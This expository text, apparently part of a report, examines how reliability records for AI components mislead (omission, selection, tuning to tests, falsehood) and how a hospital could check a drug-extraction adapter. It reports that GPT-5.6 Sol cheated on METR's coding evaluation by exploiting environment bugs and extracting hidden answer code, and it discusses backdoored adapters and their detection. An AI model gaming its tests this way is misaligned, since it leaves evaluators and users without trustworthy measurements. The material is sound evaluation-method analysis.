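A strict check can still enforce a bad requirement. When Salas applied a rule for complete paperwork to 30 sets of documents prepared separately from the rule, the rule blocked all 23 incomplete sets but also all seven complete ones, so it did no better than a rule that blocks everything. Anyone who writes admission rules for stored procedures should therefore test them on procedures that should be admitted.

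### Status and expiry dates

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity of Architectural Decisions*, propose that every engineering claim carry a status and an expiry date. A claim starts as a conjecture, moves up when somebody checks its logic, and moves up again when it passes a practical test. Each status caps the claim's reliability score, at 0.35 for a conjecture and 0.75 for a claim that is only logically consistent. Informal impressions can't raise the score above 0.70, even if ten people share them. Gilda and Gilda accept that a practitioner could reasonably call these caps arbitrary.

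They also require someone outside the process that generated a claim to approve it. Otherwise, an agent could build up confidence in its advice by citing its own earlier output. For now they expect the approver to be a person, though an independent program might do it later.

To combine evidence, they take the lowest score instead of the average. Suppose the choice of a database is based on a speed test scored at 0.95, a traffic forecast at 0.70 and the vendor's documentation at 0.90. The combined score is 0.70, which shows that the forecast needs better evidence. An average would give 0.85 and obscure that weakness.

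As with Zhao's rule for voting models, the minimum can be the best case rather than a cautious estimate. If the scores were probabilities, the chance that all three premises hold could be as low as 0.55. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that the rule also undervalues independent confirmation, because three separate studies scored at 0.8 count no more than one. The rule is better for finding the weakest premise than for estimating reliability.

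When evidence passes its expiry date, its score drops to 0.1 until somebody tests it again, documents a reason to waive the expiry or retires the decision. The same applies to evidence against a claim, since an old failure may no longer occur. Gilda and Gilda applied these criteria to 62 decisions in two of their own projects and found that 14 had evidence that expired within two months. The teams had discovered 12 of these only during incidents or while reworking code. However, the researchers set the expiry periods themselves, and shorter periods produce more expired evidence. An expired test also doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

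### A procedure with 18 successes in 20 uses

Suppose the hospital has an agent that checks discharge letters. The agent has saved a procedure for letters that list the same drug twice, which is to keep the entry with the later date and then check that the units match. The store records that the procedure succeeded in 18 of 20 uses, all with model A and on letters from adult wards.

If the 20 letters are independent and the results were scored correctly, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from 68 to 99 per cent. A judge as accurate as the one in the ReasoningBank study would mislabel about five of the 20 results, which is more than the number of failures recorded. The hospital should therefore have a pharmacist check the results and leave out any letters from which the agent derived the procedure.

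The count also doesn't show that the procedure helped. Model A might have handled 18 of the letters correctly without it, or even 19.

The hospital then replaces model A with model B:

| Claim | With model A | After the switch to model B |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure's text, hash and author | Recorded | Keep |
| 18 successes in 20 uses on adult letters | Measured | Keep, naming model A |
| A success rate of 68 to 99 per cent on such letters | Supported, if a pharmacist scored them | Unknown for model B |
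| Better results than with no procedure | Unknown without a comparison | Unknown |
| The two failures | Measured | Keep as test cases |
| Success on children's letters | Unknown | Unknown |

Gilda and Gilda's method would instead discount the old evidence, subtracting 0.1 from a score when the new context is similar and 0.4 when it is different. A score of 0.9 would become 0.8 or 0.5. But somebody has to decide whether model B counts as similar, and neither discount accounts for a procedure that makes the new model worse, as the spreadsheet skill did for GPT-5.4-mini, so marking the claim as unknown is more accurate.

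The developers can resolve it by running model B on new letters with and without the procedure, as they would with an adapter, and looking at the letters that only one of the two attempts gets right. If the procedure made no difference, each of these letters would be equally likely to favour either side, and the chance that six out of six would favour the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. With five letters, it is about 6 per cent. A trial of 20 letters may therefore produce too few of these letters if model B gets most of the 20 right either way.

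If model B succeeds on seven of its first ten letters with the procedure, the store should not combine the results into 25 successes in 30 uses, because that rate, 83 per cent, describes neither model. The record needs a separate line for each model. Model B's interval, 35 to 93 per cent, is still too wide to show whether its success rate is lower than the other model's. Both lines also need a fixed expiry date if the hospital rents a model that its supplier can update without notice.

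## How records can mislead, and when to rely on one

Keeping a separate line for each model stops the hospital from combining results that don't belong together. But each line depends on whoever produced it, and it can mislead in four ways. Suppose the drug-extraction adapter comes with a stated accuracy of 99.7 per cent. The maker may not have mentioned that every test letter was typed (*omission*). It may have trained 20 adapters and reported only the best score (*selection*). It may have adjusted the adapter until it did well on that test (*tuning to the test*). Or it may have invented the number or hidden something in the adapter (*deliberate falsehood*).

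A digital signature verifies in all four cases. Only falsehood requires an intention to deceive, so a hospital that looks only for dishonest suppliers will miss a misleading record from an honest supplier that kept the best of 20 adapters.

### Omission

A record can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as withdrawn.

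A withdrawn model's score reflects the questions that visitors asked while it was active, and those questions changed over time. For example, Russian questions rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four. The team chose the simulation's win rates, so the result shows that withdrawing a model can distort a ranking, but not how much the real ranking was distorted.

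An issuer may also fail to mention faults in the test itself. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated models' scores on five benchmarks after removing tasks that an audit had flagged as faulty. Removing only the tasks with major faults changed the scores enough to matter for ranking decisions. The study recommends publishing the corrected score next to the original.

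Omissions are easy to fix once somebody notices them. A reader will ask about a field that the issuer left blank, but is less likely to ask about information that the format has no field for.

### Selection

Suppose a maker trains 20 variants of an adapter, each of which is truly 80 per cent accurate, and tests each on 500 items. Chance alone makes the scores differ, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

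Suppose a maker tests 20 adapters on 500 items, each adapter has a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the maker reports only the highest score. If the scores are independent, the highest will be, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The maker will therefore report about 83.3 per cent for an adapter that is no better than the other 19. On 500 new items, the same adapter would average 80 per cent.

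An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for choosing the best of several variants. A single variant's 95 per cent interval lies entirely above its true accuracy about 2.5 per cent of the time. For the best of 20 variants, this happens about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.975²⁰).

Choosing the best-scoring variant is still sensible when the variants differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies vary as much as the measurement errors do, the winner will on average score about 84.7 per cent and have a true accuracy of about 82.4 per cent, so half of its apparent advantage is real. The maker should choose that variant, measure it again on new items and report the second result.

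#### Similar variants

Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two variants, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of five fine-tuned models. It was 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions, but 0.46 for the score a leaderboard would use to rank the models. That score gave two tests equal weight, and the smaller test, with 1,319 questions, caused 91 per cent of its random variation.

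For the 20 adapters, a correlation of 0.46 would lower the expected winning score from 83.3 to 82.5 per cent, and a correlation of 0.90 would lower it to 81.1. The correct correlation also depends on what counts as a random sample. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects from the larger test instead of single questions, the correlation of the ranking scores rose to 0.92.

Since outsiders don't know how many variants a maker tried, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. They applied this to 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the next. For 391 of these, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the maker had tested only one model. Of the other three, one would lose statistical support if the maker had tried as few as three variants. A lead on a later version of the leaderboard survived every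 adjustment they showed.

#### Evidence from a leaderboard

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, and that the site let some companies withhold scores they didn't want. To measure the advantage, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, but a company that could withhold the lower score would still have gained four places. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

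Most of the lead researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on judging the site's motives.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrects for selection among published models. It draws 5,000 random samples of the test tasks, ranks the models on each sample, and uses the results to adjust their scores. The method needs every model's result on every task, so it can't correct for variants that a maker tested in private. A record should therefore state how many variants the maker tested, as well as how many it trained.

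### Tuning to the test

When a component is selected for its high test score, it is worse than the score suggests because the score was inflated by luck. A component tuned to the test does perform that well on it, but less well elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues trained the same base model three times, with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, and tested each version on 500 held-out questions of the kind asked there. Another language model compared the answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

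| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena questions more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The team trained each version only once, so the drop could be chance, but there was clearly no comparable gain on MMLU.

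The improvement is real for anyone whose questions resemble those on Chatbot Arena, but a reader would be wrong to take the win rate as a measure of general quality. Similarly, an adapter trained on letters from one hospital's template could do very well on that hospital's letters and poorly on others.

Makers can also tune a model to a test without copying any of its questions, for example by choosing training data in the same proportions as the test. Some training proofs allow a search of the training data for exact test questions, but that search wouldn't reveal this kind of tuning.

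#### When the model exploits the test

A model's behaviour during testing can also make its score reflect the test more than the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

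METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
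|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably. METR judged the model's ability partly from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

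An issuer who published any of the three figures without the scoring rule would mislead readers. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the exact instructions belong in the operating conditions.

### Deliberate falsehood

A supplier that invents an error rate risks exposure if a user tests the component and gets a very different result. A false claim is harder to expose when it concerns unwanted behaviour that doesn't appear in normal use or ordinary tests. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical method can detect every case of such hidden behaviour in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

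Their proof concerns the worst case, and many tampered components may be easier to find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes hidden behaviour caused by poisoned training data from the cryptographic kind. It also cites later work by Goldwasser and others on removing hidden behaviour without first detecting it.

There is some encouraging evidence that tampering can be detected in adapters. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector that examines an adapter's weights without running the model. (LoRA is the common adapter design that adds BA to a layer's weights.) They calibrated a separate version for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 tampered adapters per family. They then tested each version on 50 clean and 50 tampered adapters not used for calibration, and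 all 300 classifications were correct.

With 50 tampered adapters per family, a perfect result still allows a miss rate of up to 5.8 per cent, and the same limit applies to false alarms. On a site with 1,000 adapters, ten of them tampered, a false-alarm rate of 5.8 per cent would flag about 57 clean ones. The test and calibration adapters contained the same two kinds of tampering, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would find other kinds.

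Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector. They describe robustness against adaptive attackers as an open problem, which matters because attackers can study a published detector. A user also needs labelled examples of clean and tampered adapters before applying the method to a new model family.

### Remedies and their costs

An issuer's claim deserves more trust if somebody else could prove it wrong. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose basing trust in AI systems that produce and share knowledge partly on falsifiability and demonstrated competence, with technical provenance systems as support. Several arrangements could make component records easier to challenge.

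#### Secret tests

Suppliers can't easily tune a component to a test they can't see. Somebody has to write the test and keep replacing it, because each use can reveal part of it. When a model runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier receives every question a tester sends. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 per cent of the Chatbot Arena questions they received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. The hospital can avoid this problem by running the adapter on its own computers, so that the maker never sees the letters used in the test.

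Even when a test is secret, a supplier that submits 20 variants and sees their scores can publish only the best one. Singh and colleagues therefore want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. With three equally good variants, the expected excess in the earlier example would fall from 3.3 to 1.5 points. The limit wouldn't help much if a company could test three more the following week, unless the site also published all the scores.

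Outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes, either. The tester could publish a hash of the questions beforehand and the questions themselves after retiring the test. Readers could then confirm that nobody had changed them in the meantime.

#### Independent issuers

An outside tester has less reason to rate a component too favorably, but charges a fee and needs access that only the supplier can give. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this access can limit independence. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without its usual safeguards, access to its unedited reasoning and information about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

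METR reports that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information and that it changed none of the conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An issuer working under such an agreement should disclose it in the record, as METR did.

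Independent testing also doesn't solve the selection problem if the supplier chooses the tester. A supplier could commission five institutes and publish only the most favourable report. To prevent this, institutes would have to register each evaluation before starting it and publish every result.

#### Penalties

A penalty discourages false records only if it outweighs the likely gain. If a false record earns a supplier €100,000 and investigators catch one such supplier in ten, the penalty has to exceed €1 million. Someone also has to investigate and prove what the supplier knew, and penalties have little effect on an anonymous uploader or a company beyond the court's reach.

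Harsh penalties could also make records less useful. A supplier who fears punishment for an honest mistake might replace a specific error rate with a vague description or mark the field as unresolved. It would be better to punish invented results and concealed tests than to punish every figure that turns out to be wrong.

#### Revocation

When someone discovers a fault, the issuer can withdraw the record by adding a notice to a published list, which users' systems can check before loading a component. The issuer has to keep the list available and protect it from forged notices, which an attacker could use to disable a sound component. If the hospital checks the list once a day, it may keep using an adapter for up to a day after the adapter's record is withdrawn.

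Revocation does nothing until somebody discovers the fault. A notice that identifies the adapter by its hash will miss copies that other developers have merged, compressed or saved in another format. Users need to follow the parent links in each record to find those copies. Withdrawing a record doesn't prove that the component is dangerous, so the notice should give the reason for the withdrawal.

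#### Retesting in the place of use

The hospital can best guard against omission, selection and tuning by testing the adapter on its own recent letters, which the maker didn't choose and couldn't adjust the adapter to. The main drawback is the labour. If two pharmacists each spend five minutes on every letter, 1,000 letters take them about 167 hours between them.

This test can miss rare cases, as any random test can, and it isn't designed to find behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden. The hospital can also mislead itself if it tries 20 suppliers' adapters on the same 500 letters and buys the best, because the winning score will be too high for the same reason as before. It needs a second set of letters to measure the adapter it chose.

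### How much a pass lowers the risk

The hospital now has to combine what it knows about a supplier with the result of a check. Here, a component is *unsound* if its record is seriously wrong. Suppose 5 per cent of components are unsound, and a check passes 98 per cent of sound ones and 20 per cent of unsound ones.

Of 10,000 components, 500 are unsound and 9,500 are sound. The check passes 100 of the unsound ones and 9,310 of the sound ones. The proportion of unsound components among those that pass is

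100 / (100 + 9,310) ≈ 1.1 per cent

Now suppose suppliers learn to get unsound components through the check 90 per cent of the time. It then passes 450 of them, and the risk after a pass is 450 / 9,760, or about 4.6 per cent. This is hardly better than the 5 per cent with which the hospital started. A fail also becomes less informative, because a larger share of the failures are sound components that failed by mistake:

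| Unsound components that pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% | 68% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 21% |

The hospital may not notice the change, because the overall pass rate rises only from 94.1 to 97.6 per cent. It could monitor the check by regularly submitting components with known faults, but this would measure only how well the check finds faults of that kind.

The risk that remains after a pass also depends on how common unsound components are. If 20 per cent were unsound, a pass on the original check would leave a risk of 4.9 per cent. An anonymous upload therefore needs a stronger check than an adapter from a supplier whose earlier records have proved accurate.

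#### A second check

Suppose the hospital adds a private check with the original pass rates of 98 and 20 per cent. If the two checks fail independently, a component that passes both has a risk of about 1.0 per cent, even though suppliers have learned to pass the public check 90 per cent of the time.

A second check adds almost nothing if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose two checks each pass the same 20 per cent of unsound components. The risk after two passes is then still 1.1 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent if the checks were independent. A weight-based detector combined with a test on local letters is therefore likely to be more useful than two tests on similar letters.

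#### How much risk to accept

If r is the risk that the adapter is unsound, B the benefit from a sound one and L the loss from an unsound one, using it is worthwhile on average when

r < B / (B + L)

Suppose a sound adapter would save the hospital €40,000 a year and an unsound one would cost it €2 million. The hospital should use the adapter only if the chance that it is unsound is below about 2.0 per cent, so it should accept a risk of 1.1 per cent but not 4.6 per cent.

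The hospital could also reduce the possible loss. Having pharmacists review every extracted dose might halve the saving to €20,000 but cut the loss to €200,000. The limit would then rise to 9.1 per cent, and even the weakened check would be enough. For harm to patients, the hospital may prefer a fixed limit to one based on average savings and losses in money, but it still has to decide how much risk is acceptable before it sees the result of the check.

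### What must hold at the moment of use

A decision to adopt the adapter can become out of date before the next letter arrives. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives a formal account of when an AI system may rely on a message and act on it. In the paper's example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. It checks the draft application and records that the draft is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The successful check is still in the agent's working text and still true of the old draft, but the agent can't use it to submit the new one.

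Under their account, a system is justified in taking an action only if four conditions hold when it acts:

- **The claim is reliable.** The message actually makes the claim, the system has nothing in its working text that contradicts the message, and both the sources and accepted knowledge of the subject support the claim.
- **The evidence is current.** No later event has invalidated it.
- **The system has authority.** Whoever must give permission has given it.
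- **The effect is permitted.** The rules allow the particular change that the system is about to make.

For the hospital, the claim might be that the adapter makes errors in at most 0.52 per cent of letters like the one at hand. The evidence is current if the adapter and base model are the ones tested and the record hasn't expired or been revoked. Authority might come from the head pharmacist. The permitted effect might be to add a draft entry to the patient's chart, but not to order the drug.

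Alglave and Cousot also examine what happens when a system stores information too coarsely. If an app keeps the same thumbnail for a clear passport scan and a blurred one, the thumbnail can show that the app received an image, but not whether the digits are legible. Likewise, a hospital database that records only "tested on letters" can't show whether the test included scanned letters like the one the adapter is about to process.

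When a system can't observe everything, they let it proceed only if every situation that matches its observations would pass the checks. Suppose the supplier can replace the base model without notice, and the hospital's software can't read the version number. The model might then be an untested one, so the software should refuse. It could proceed if the supplier reported the version with each answer.

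The authority check searches the log of past events for the required permission, so it would still find one that someone later withdrew. The hospital has to define withdrawal as an event that makes the old permission invalid, and make sure the software is notified of each withdrawal. If someone changes the adapter and nobody records the change, the log will still appear to be in order.

Alglave and Cousot used automated checking to work through a small passport example, but they did not test their account on a working hospital or passport system. Users have to supply the subject knowledge, the links between sources and claims, and the rules. A program that refuses every action would also satisfy the safety conditions, so the hospital should count the sound uses that its software blocks.

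### A decision procedure

The hospital's developers can combine these checks as follows:

1. Decide what the adapter will be allowed to do, estimate the benefit and the possible loss, and set the highest acceptable risk.
2. Check that the record still applies to this adapter and the planned use. If it doesn't, treat the reliability figure as unknown.
3. Find out how many variants the maker tested, who chose the test items, whether the maker could see them and how the tester scored doubtful attempts. If the answers are missing, don't use the published figure as an estimate of performance.
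4. Estimate how often such components are unsound and how often unsound ones pass the available checks. For a check that suppliers have had time to study, use a high pass rate, such as 90 per cent.
5. If the risk is above the limit, test the adapter on letters that the maker has never seen, or have a pharmacist review its output. If neither brings the risk below the limit, don't use it.
6. Before each use, have the software confirm the adapter and base-model versions, the expiry date, the revocation list, the operating conditions and the permission for the action. If it can't confirm one of these, it should send the letter to a pharmacist.
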